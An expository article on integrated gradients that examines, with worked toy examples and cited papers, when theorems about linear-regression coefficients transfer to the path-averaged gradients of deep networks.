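# Integrated gradients and the transfer of linear-model results to deep networks

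## How does integrated gradients turn one prediction into a linear sum?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. It gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the network's output minus its output on a reference input, called the baseline, such as an all-black image. The list of numbers is called an attribution. Three researchers at Google, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, introduced the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and gave it its current form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it remains the most widely used of the path methods, which accumulate gradients along a route between two inputs.

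A linear regression's prediction is also a sum of per-feature contributions, by construction. Because of this resemblance, some researchers have taken a theorem about linear models, restated it in terms of attributions and tried it on a deep network. Whether such a transfer works depends on how far the resemblance goes, which can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

### Coefficients and contributions

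The output of a linear model is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights, or coefficients, are the same for every input. Least-squares regression is the usual way to fit them, but what follows applies to weights obtained by any method.

Each feature in a linear model has a coefficient and a contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's value, and the two can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment's coefficient is nearly ten times the first's. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted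 $115,000 and the second only $10,000 (the paper misprints this as $1,000, which doesn't match its own total). The investor would use the coefficients to decide where to put the next dollar, and the contributions to see where the predicted total came from. Ancona and colleagues call coefficients local and contributions global, but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses those two words the other way round, so "coefficient" and "contribution" are the safer names.

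A contribution of wᵢxᵢ quietly compares the input with an input of all zeros. With some other baseline x′, the constant b cancels and the comparison becomes

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) as the canonical attribution for a linear model and want any method for nonlinear models to agree with it in the linear case. They also show that when the weights are uncertain, the variance of a contribution grows with the square of the feature's distance from the baseline. A modest error in a weight can therefore cause a large error in the explanation of an unusual input.

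Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability, so the contributions add up to the score before that function is applied, not to the probability. It is a one-layer model, meaning that it applies one scalar function to a weighted sum.

### The gradient as a substitute for coefficients

A deep network has no single weight for each feature. Inception, the Google researchers' running example, is an image classifier with 22 layers. Its first layer's weights leave out most of the computation, and its later layers' weights apply to internal quantities that mean nothing to a human reader.

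A network does have a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. In a linear model, the rate for feature i is exactly the coefficient wᵢ. Practitioners inspect these coefficients to understand and debug linear models, and in their 2016 paper Sundararajan and colleagues propose the gradient as the natural counterpart for deep models. The 2017 paper shifts the comparison from coefficients to contributions, the products of coefficient and feature value. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, an Unofficial Google Data Science blog post based on that paper, states that the aim is to "mimic" the inspection of a linear model. The inventors of IG therefore intended its likeness to regression from the start.

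The obvious first attempt is to multiply each feature by its gradient at the input. This fails on a network with one feature. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise (most image networks contain large numbers of these units). The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 as well. Yet the output is 1 at this input and 0 at the baseline x = 0, and x is the only feature that could have made the difference.

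Well-trained networks routinely sit on such a plateau. In the blog post's main example, Inception labels a picture "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, while the products of gradient and pixel value sum to 0.000046. For the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and raised the brightness of each from black to normal. The winning label's score levelled off for all thirty, and for most of them it did so by a fifth of normal brightness. The final step, which converts scores into probabilities, would flatten the curve anyway, but the scores before that step also levelled off, as did the activity in intermediate layers.

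The gradient can also highlight the wrong pixels. In a photograph that Inception classified as a reflex camera, the pixels with large gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. This is only one image, but the result suggests that the classification did not depend mainly on those pixels.

Gradients can be noisy as well as flat. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe how the gradient in very deep networks can locally resemble white noise. They fed a network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output itself. Any explanation that relies on the gradient at a single point picks up that noise.

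### Averaging along the way

The brightness experiment also suggests a remedy. The score of a nearly black image is still climbing, so the gradients there are large, and they are informative in a way that the gradient at the finished image is not. IG moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient over the whole line, and multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature:

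IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). For the one-feature network above, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average derivative is ½ and x changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole difference in output.

The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at position t on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).

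1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt.
2. By the chain rule, g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with each derivative taken at position t, because feature i moves along the line at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. The factors xᵢ − x′ᵢ don't depend on t, so they come out of the integral. What remains is Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

The first step has a problem because a ReLU has no derivative at its kink. The 2017 paper assumes only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. A less exotic example is max(x₁, x₂), which image networks use to pool neighbouring values. Its partial derivatives don't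 exist where x₁ = x₂, and the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) lies entirely within that set. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring a limit on how steep f can get and differentiability at almost every point of the path. Common deep networks meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on where the line runs.

Economists have used the IG formula since Aumann and Shapley's 1974 work to divide the cost of a joint project among the parties whose demands created it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes IG as that cost-sharing rule applied to machine learning. The baseline can be a real input rather than one that represents absence. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses an earlier run of a forecasting model as the baseline and a later run as the input, then splits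 the difference between the two forecasts among the inputs that changed between them.

In an example of the finished sum from the 2016 paper, a language model has read "the shareholders claimed more" and gives the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307.

| Word | IG attribution | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
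| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |

The attributions add up to 0.5322, close to the probability, and most of the total comes from "more", as an English speaker would expect. The gradients are tiny, and the one for "more" is negative.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over finitely many points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise users to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total. But attributions can pass this check and still be inaccurate, because errors in individual features can cancel in the sum. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) noticed that for a ReLU network the line breaks into finitely many pieces with a constant gradient on each, so a program can compute the integral exactly. When they compared exact and sampled attributions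 on three small image classifiers, the sampled ones had relative errors of 25 to 45%, even with enough sample points for the total to come out about right. These errors probably matter more to people who treat attributions as regression terms than to people who only look at heatmaps.

The 2016 paper gives two pieces of evidence, both for Inception, that the average gradient is a better guide to what matters than the gradient at the input. Blacking out the pixels with the highest IG scores lowered the network's score more than blacking out those with the highest gradients, on average over 150 images. And on 82 of 100 images with a human-drawn box around the object, IG placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box. The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in both tests. Images with blacked-out pixels look unlike the training data, so the score may drop only because the image is unusual,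 and sometimes the background is evidence for the label.

### Coefficients that belong to one input

Now collect the averaged derivatives into a vector,

w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

and completeness becomes

f(x) − f(x′) = w(x) · (x − x′)

This is the linear-regression formula with w replaced by w(x), the path-averaged gradient. It is exact, however nonlinear the network is. Butler and colleagues describe the entries of w(x) as the nonlinear analogue of a linear model's weights. If f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere, so the path average is also w for any input and baseline, and IG gives the ordinary contributions wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

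In a one-layer model, the coefficients can vary, but only by a common factor. Sotoudeh and Thakur use a toy loan model with an approval score of ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3), where income is in thousands of dollars. Take as baseline a 20-year-old who earns $30,000, and as input the same person at 30 with $50,000. Over the first third of the straight line from baseline to input, the score is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0); over the rest, the gradient is (−1.7, 1). The average gradient, about (−1.13, 0.67), gives the coefficients. Ten more years of age contribute −11.33 and another $20,000 of income contributes +13.33, which add up to the score of 2. The coefficients are two thirds of the model's weights, so their ratio is unchanged. This holds for every one-layer model because its gradient is always a multiple of one fixed weight vector, and averaging can change that vector's length or sign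 but not the relative weights of the features.

A product is one of the simplest functions for which the direction of w(x) changes with x. Let f(x) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0). The gradient at x is (x₂, x₁), and its average over the straight line from the origin to x is half of that, so w(x) = (x₂/2, x₁/2).

| Input | Output | Path-averaged gradient | Contributions | Actual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
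| (2, 3) | 6 | (1.5, 1) | 3 and 3 | (3, 2) |
| (4, 3) | 12 | (1.5, 2) | 6 and 6 | (3, 4) |

Only x₁ changes between the two rows. Its coefficient stays at 1.5, but the coefficient of x₂ doubles. In a regression without interaction terms, changing one feature can't change another feature's coefficient.

Nor do these coefficients give the effect of a change. Someone at (2, 3) who reads 1.5 as a regression coefficient will expect the output to rise by 3 when x₁ goes from 2 to 4. It rises by 6. Differentiating the identity f(x) − f(x′) = w(x) · (x − x′) shows where the rest comes from:

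∂f/∂xⱼ = wⱼ(x) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂wᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first term is the coefficient. The second is the effect that changing feature j has through all the coefficients, which is zero in a linear model. At (2, 3), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1.5 from the first term plus 3 × 0.5 from the second, or 3 in total. A regression coefficient is both the change in output per unit change in a feature and the multiplier that produces the feature's contribution. In a network, the gradient gives the local rate of change and the path-averaged gradient is the multiplier, and the two can differ greatly, as they do on Inception's plateaus.

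The contributions can also fail to predict the effect of removing a feature. Setting x₁ to 0 in the product reduces the output by all 6 units, although the contribution of x₁ is only 3. Ancona and colleagues proved, for IG and four related methods, that the contributions of every group of features add up to the drop in output from zeroing that group if and only if the model behaves linearly. In their experiments, the two matched almost perfectly for nearly every group size in a very shallow network that judged the sentiment of film reviews, as though each word's effect did not depend on its neighbours.

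Attributions alone can't distinguish a linear function from one whose features interact. At (2, 3), the linear function 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the product x₁x₂ both have attributions of 3 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in 2016 that per-feature scores cannot represent interactions between features.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, with a zero baseline, IG amounts to choosing the linear model whose gradients best match the network's over scaled-down copies of the input. The fitted weights are the attributions themselves, including the input factor. They also prove that a linear model that fits a network closely over one neighbourhood must fit badly over some other, with an error at least as large as the network's distance from the whole class of linear models. For IG, the neighbourhood is the line segment from the baseline to the input,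 so it differs for each input.

Regression theory is mostly about a single coefficient vector w that applies to every input. It describes, for example, how a penalty on large coefficients changes w, or how the weight is split between two correlated features. A deep network has a separate w(x) for each input, and w(x) also changes with the baseline and path. Which results about fixed coefficients still hold when the coefficients depend on the input?

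## Is that linear decomposition unique?

The path-averaged gradient is only one of infinitely many coefficient vectors that reproduce a prediction exactly. For a given input and baseline, completeness is a single equation,

c₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + c_d(x_d − x′_d) = f(x) − f(x′)

with d unknowns, one coefficient per feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the equation leaves 150,527 dimensions of freedom.

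Completeness has trivial solutions, such as giving every feature an equal share of the change in output or giving the whole change to one arbitrary pixel. These work for any function, even a table of random numbers, so the existence of a linear sum is no evidence about the network.

Linear regression avoids this problem because one coefficient vector has to fit every input. In a network, the equation for one input doesn't constrain the coefficients for another, so any information in the coefficients comes from the rule used to select them.

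### Changing the route or the baseline

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. More generally, a path method follows some curve between them and credits each feature with the change in output due to that feature's movement. The attributions add up to the total change in output for any reasonably smooth curve, by the same proof as for the straight line.

Take f(x) = x₁x₂ again, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). If x₁ rises to 2 first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ is credited with nothing. When x₂ then rises to 3, it is credited with all 6 units of the output. In the opposite order, x₁ is credited with all 6.

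| Baseline | Route to (2, 3) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line (IG) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | once anticlockwise around the rectangle, then straight | −3 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | straight line (IG) | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | straight line (IG) | 0 | 6 |

The curve (2tᵃ, 3tᵇ) gives contributions of 6a/(a+b) and 6b/(a+b), so varying a and b produces any split between the two extremes.

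In a linear model, a new baseline shifts each contribution by a fixed amount but doesn't change the coefficients. In the product, it changes the coefficients too: IG's are (1.5, 1) from the baseline (0, 0) and (2, 1.5) from (1, 1). *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes the usual practice as choosing a baseline that the network scores near zero. This rule fixes the total to be explained, but not how to divide it between the inputs. The product is 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and from these baselines IG gives contributions of (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0), respectively.

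### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The best-known alternative to IG is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in every possible order. Each feature's attribution is the average change in output when that feature switches. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of path methods. With n features there are n! orders, and the time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with n, so most software approximates it.

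For x₁x₂, averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3), the same as IG. The two methods give different results for x₁²x₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient at position t is (2t², t²), which averages to the IG contributions (2/3, 1/3). The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the feature that switches second gets the whole unit and each feature is second in one of the two orders.

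In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG always divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If one feature is raised to the 100th power and the other to the first, IG attributes 100/101 of the output to the feature with the larger exponent, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. They consider IG's division equitable and the equal split naive.

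That judgement depends on the question being asked. The Shapley value uses only the outputs at the corners of the box, where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. If the baseline values are 0 and the input values are 1, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ agree at all four corners. Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is absent has no reason to treat these functions differently. IG's answer also depends on how a feature is recorded. If a table lists the areas of square plots instead of their side lengths, for example, x₁ is replaced by its square, u. Then x₁²x₂ becomes u·x₂, and IG splits the output equally between the two features, although the predictions and the Shapley value are unchanged.

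For one-layer models, though, IG has an advantage over the Shapley value. Take f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)³, which weights both features equally, with the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline. IG splits the output of 64 into 16 and 48, and dividing these by the feature values gives both features a coefficient of 16. The Shapley value splits it into 19 and 45, which gives coefficients of 19 and 15 even though the model treats the features identically. A finding about the relative weights in a logistic regression therefore also holds for IG coefficients, but generally not for coefficients computed from Shapley values.

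### What the axioms settle

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG was the only practical method with certain desirable properties, or axioms. Besides completeness, the main ones were:

- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions.
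- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output receives zero.
- **Symmetry preservation:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

The argument for uniqueness consisted of two claims, both incorrect: that only path methods satisfy completeness and the first three axioms, and that only the straight path also preserves symmetry.

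The claim about path methods rested on Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem is sound, but these assumptions do not hold for networks. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be able to go negative. If negative attributions are allowed, the axioms do not exclude paths that double back on themselves, such as the circuit around the rectangle in the table. That path gives x₁ a contribution of −3, although raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the rectangle, and it still satisfies completeness and the first three axioms.

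Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry argument. The symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases, curved in all others, and still satisfy the axiom.

To repair the first claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, meaning a path on which no feature reverses direction. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that use a monotone path, and averages of them. These still include the Shapley value, so singling out IG requires further axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four versions of such a uniqueness result.

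| Starting point | What must be added to leave only IG |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and unit invariance |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity | Unit invariance and proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Attributions that converge when polynomials approximate a smooth function | Division of products of powers by exponent |

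Unit invariance (called affine scale invariance in the paper) means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions unchanged. Proportionality means that if a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. Symmetric monotonicity constrains a feature's coefficient, which is its attribution per unit of change and, for IG, equals the path-averaged gradient. If the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to income as to age, income's coefficient must be at least as large as age's. For networks with ReLU units, the third version also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a form of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't rely on derivatives.

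Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity are close to what someone who reads regression coefficients would expect, and the Shapley value violates both on (x₁ + x₂)³. But they are still choices, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining networks. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists. All four versions take the baseline as given, so the axioms don't help with choosing it.

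### Rotated axes, and the case against completeness

Some researchers apply IG between a network's hidden layers to measure how much each internal activation contributes to a later one. This setting offers another argument for the straight line. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, usually with no natural set of axes, so an analyst can rotate the axes freely. Suppose one rotated axis points from the baseline to the actual activation vector. The two vectors differ only along that axis, so it seems reasonable to give it all the credit. IG always does this, because it multiplies each coefficient by the change along the corresponding axis, and the change along every other axis is zero. A bent path has to move along some other axis on the way, and for some functions that axis will receive credit.

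Rotating the axes in the product example so that one of them runs from (0, 0) to (2, 3) changes the attributions to 6 and 0. For any single input, an axis that runs from the baseline to the input gets all of the attribution, whatever the network computes. An analyst therefore has to compare many inputs to find directions that the network uses repeatedly.

A more basic objection is that attributions needn't be complete. IG counts gradients near the baseline to reach the right total, but it isn't obvious why a network's behaviour on nearly black images should help explain its response to a photograph. An alternative is to report the effect of removing each feature. In the product, removing either feature lowers the output by 6, so the effects are correct but sum to 12 for an output of 6, which violates completeness. The usual reply is that numbers without a fixed total aren't shares of anything.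 Someone who only wants to know what happens when a feature disappears doesn't need completeness, but a comparison with the terms of a regression does.

### Recent changes to the path and the weights

Most recent variants of IG change the path. This makes no difference on a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere and each feature's attribution is its weight times its total change. But on a one-layer model with an S-shaped output, if some features change early and others late, their gradients come from different parts of the curve, so their coefficients are usually no longer a common multiple of the fitted weights. A variant can therefore produce better heatmaps but be less suitable for carrying over results about logistic regression.

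Salek and Enguehard look for a path that avoids steep regions of the function. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and its output was nearly flat except at the boundary. IG nevertheless gave very different attributions to points on the same plateau. When a straight line ran through the steep region for much of its length, one coordinate could receive a large positive score and the other a large negative one that cancelled it. Their method, Geodesic IG, reduced this effect. (A geodesic is a shortest path, here with distance measured by changes in the network's output.)

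They also tested the method on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard image collection, by masking the pixels with the highest attributions and recording the drop in the predicted class's probability. The average drop across masking levels was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for ordinary IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. Multiplying each pixel by its plain gradient also gave 0.21, so IG's averaging brought no benefit on this measure. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, against roughly one second for IG. They reported no confidence intervals for these results.

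The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiment. Salek and Enguehard propose that the absolute values of the attributions should sum to the absolute change in output, which would rule out cancellation between features. Their theorem states that a path has this property if and only if it is a geodesic. The linear model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (3, 2) gives contributions of 3 and −2, whose absolute values sum to 5, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic here, because the output rises steadily along it and no path can be shorter than the net change. The proposed axiom would rule out any regression in which one feature raises the prediction and another lowers it.

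The definition of distance doesn't pick out a single path either. The length of a path is the total rise and fall of the output along it. In the product example, every path on which neither feature reverses has length 6, so the attributions (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0) all come from geodesics. The paper acknowledges that geodesics are not unique where the function is flat, but this function isn't flat. In practice, the search algorithm's biases, such as staying near the straight line, have to determine which geodesic is used.

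Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a path that adds the broad structure of an image before its fine detail (*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*). They treat the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and split it into components by singular value decomposition, which ranks the components by how much of the matrix they account for. The path adds the largest components first. To score a method, they insert pixels in order of attribution, delete them in the same order, and subtract the network's average confidence during deletion from its average confidence during insertion. The spectral path had the best score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 network, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for IG, and took only about 16% longer.

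The gains on images are large, but they may not extend to other data. In a pilot study on text, the spectral method approached IG's performance only at settings that made its path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues say that their optimality result justifies how they build the path but doesn't guarantee that the attributions are faithful to the network, and that IG's straight line has no such guarantee either.

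Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight-line path but divide each step's change in output differently. Feature i gets a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is its gradient and τ is a constant, usually 3. The shares sum to 1, so completeness holds. But a feature that the model ignores has a gradient of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it receives a share too. For the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ with an unused second feature, the regression contributions are 6 and 0 when x₁ rises from 0 to 3. With τ = 3, the entropy-regularized contributions are about 4.75 and 1.25.

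In their tests on images, the method was about level with the best alternatives at ranking pixels (0.44% ahead on average) and about 47 times as stable as the next best under small perturbations of the input. Some of that stability probably comes from the formula, which keeps the shares close to equal, so they can't move far. On the one stability measure that adjusts for the size of the attributions, its lead over the next-best method on ImageNet was between 1.4 and 13 times, depending on the network. The method may suit someone who wants a steady heatmap, but it is a poor choice for transferring linear-model results to deep networks, because it doesn't reproduce regression contributions even when the model is a regression.

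### How much the choices matter in practice

A well-known problem with a black baseline is that IG gives black pixels zero attribution, even if the photograph shows a blackbird, because those pixels don't differ from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline and using training images as baselines. Salek and Enguehard show a similar failure on a picture of black jets, and their bent path does give the jets nonzero attribution. To do so, the path has to brighten those pixels and then darken them again. Their net change is still zero, so their attribution can't be a coefficient times the change in the feature, as it would be in a linear regression.

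Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their own method and measured how well the attributions overlapped with the object in the image. Baselines of a single colour gave similar overlap. Replacing black with random Gaussian noise cut the overlap by about three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly changed it on ResNet101, so the effect of a baseline can depend on the network.

Lundstrom and colleagues also identify a common class of functions for which IG can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. For example, with max(x₁, x₂) and a zero baseline, IG gives the whole output to x₂ at (1, 1.01) and to x₁ at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1.01 both times. Numerical error adds to the problem, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it can be large even when the totals look right. The spectral and entropy-regularized experiments both used 200 sampled steps, so small differences between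 methods are somewhat suspect.

In a linear model, the coefficients don't depend on the baseline or the path. A finding that a researcher carries over from linear models to a network should therefore hold under reasonable changes to both. For images, a sensible minimum is to repeat the analysis with several plausible baselines and at least one other monotone path method, using exact integration where the network allows it. In the product example, the claim that x₁ and x₂ contribute equally at (2, 3) is false when the baseline is (1, 1). The claim that neither contributes negatively holds for all three baselines in the table and for every monotone path from them.

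## What must hold for a linear-model theorem to apply to a network?

The argument for carrying a theorem from linear models to a deep network has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any coefficient vector w with certain properties satisfies the theorem.
2. For a network, IG supplies a coefficient vector w(x) for each input, with f(x) − f(x′) = w(x) · (x − x′).
3. w(x) has the properties that the proof relied on.
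4. Therefore w(x) satisfies the theorem.

The first premise has been proved mathematically, and the second is completeness. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which is easy to overlook because the formula in the second already looks like a regression. But infinitely many coefficient vectors satisfy that formula, so satisfying it does not imply that w(x) has any other properties.

Of two simple theorems about linear models, one carries over to w(x) and the other doesn't. In a linear model, if raising a feature never lowers the output, the feature's coefficient can't be negative. This also holds for w(x), because an average of derivatives that are never negative can't be negative. The second theorem says that a feature's average contribution over a set of inputs equals its contribution at the average input. Its proof moves wᵢ outside the average, which requires wᵢ to be the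 same for every input. For f(x) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), both contributions are 0 at (2, 0) and at (0, 2), but they are ½ each at the average input, (1, 1).

### What proofs about linear models rely on

The most common assumption is that a single coefficient vector applies to all inputs. This assumption is rarely explicit in proofs because it is true by definition in a linear model.

Many results about least squares also depend on the normal equations. Least squares chooses the constant b and the weights w to minimise the sum of squared residuals, where the residual rₙ is the target for example n minus the prediction. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

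Σₙ rₙ xₙᵢ = 0 for every feature i

The derivative with respect to b gives Σₙ rₙ = 0, and together these conditions mean that the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature. For a network trained on squared error, the same calculation differentiates with respect to each parameter θₖ:

Σₙ rₙ ∂f(xₙ)/∂θₖ = 0 for every parameter k

In a network, the residuals are orthogonal to the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, which usually aren't the input features. This requires training to reach a stationary point with no penalty on the weights, and in practice people often stop early or add a penalty. IG doesn't restore orthogonality to the input features, because its formula doesn't involve the residuals.

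Other proofs track how w changes during training. When gradient descent fits a linear regression from a starting point of zero, each step adds a multiple of some training inputs to w, so w is always a weighted sum of training inputs. If there are more features than examples, gradient descent therefore leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. In a network, gradient descent changes the parameters, and the effect of a step on w(x) depends on the current weights in every layer.

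Finally, some theorems make assumptions about the data, such as independent features or Gaussian noise. For a network, these assumptions place no constraint on much of the line between the baseline and the input, over which IG averages gradients. For example, a point on that line may be a photograph dimmed to a tenth of its brightness, which may look like nothing in the training set. This is harmless in a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere.

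### Functions, training and data

It helps to sort linear-model results by what they are about. A coefficient of zero features in all three kinds.

| What the result is about | Example for a linear model | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed function | A feature with a zero coefficient never affects the output | The function |
| What training produces | A large enough penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets some of them to exactly zero | The function, the loss, the penalty and often the optimiser |
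| How coefficients relate to the data | A zero least-squares coefficient means that the feature is uncorrelated with the target once the other features are accounted for | The function, the normal equations and the data |

Only results about a fixed function depend on the function alone, so an analyst with a trained network can in principle check them without knowing its training method or data. These results can still be false for w(x), and often they hold only in a modified form. In the product example, the coefficient of x₁ is x₂/2, which is zero at (2, 0), although x₁ matters at (2, 3). A zero coefficient at one input therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the feature.

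If a feature's coefficient is zero at every input, the network's derivative with respect to that feature is zero all along the line from the baseline to any input (for a ReLU network, except perhaps at isolated points). This is because the coefficient at each point on the line is the average of the derivative between the baseline and that point, and this average can stay at zero only if the derivative is zero. So the linear result holds for networks if we replace "the coefficient is zero" with "the coefficient is zero for every input".

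Results about training can't be applied to a network just by rewording them. The lasso (the penalised regression in the table) penalises the coefficients directly, but the corresponding penalty on a network acts on the weights in its layers, and w(x) is a complicated function of those weights. Applying results about data requires showing both that training leaves the network in a state that satisfies some equivalent of the normal equations and that this constrains w(x).

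Attribution researchers sometimes treat a claim about the function a model computes as a claim about the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against reading attributions as causal effects, which would require assumptions about how the data arose. Completeness is a property of the function, so it cannot establish a claim about the data.

### How far the coefficients can move

A proof that assumes one coefficient vector might still hold approximately if w(x) changes slowly from input to input. Suppose the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, meaning the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Take two inputs, x and z, with the same baseline x′.

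1. At position t, the line to x has reached x′ + t(x − x′) and the line to z has reached x′ + t(z − x′). These points are t‖x − z‖ apart.
2. The gradients at the two points therefore differ by at most Lt‖x − z‖.
3. The difference between two averages is at most the average of the differences, and the average of t between 0 and 1 is ½.

This gives

‖w(x) − w(z)‖ ≤ (L/2)‖x − z‖

For a linear model, L is 0 and the coefficients don't change from one input to another. The factor of ½ appears because the two lines start at the same point, so their early gradients are nearly equal. If the baselines also differ, the distance between them is added to the distance between the inputs. The product x₁x₂ shows that the bound can't be improved. Its gradient, (x₂, x₁), has L = 1, and its coefficients, (x₂/2, x₁/2), differ between any two inputs by exactly half the distance between those inputs.

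Contributions are less stable than coefficients because each contribution is a coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. The bound that Lundstrom and colleagues prove for the contributions is the function's largest slope plus L/2 times the size of the input range.

ReLU networks don't satisfy the assumption, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Take f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0). At (1.001, 1) the coefficients are (1, −1), and at (1, 1.001) they are (0, 0). The inputs are only about 0.0014 apart, but the coefficients are about 1.4 apart, and they stay that far apart however close the inputs get on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

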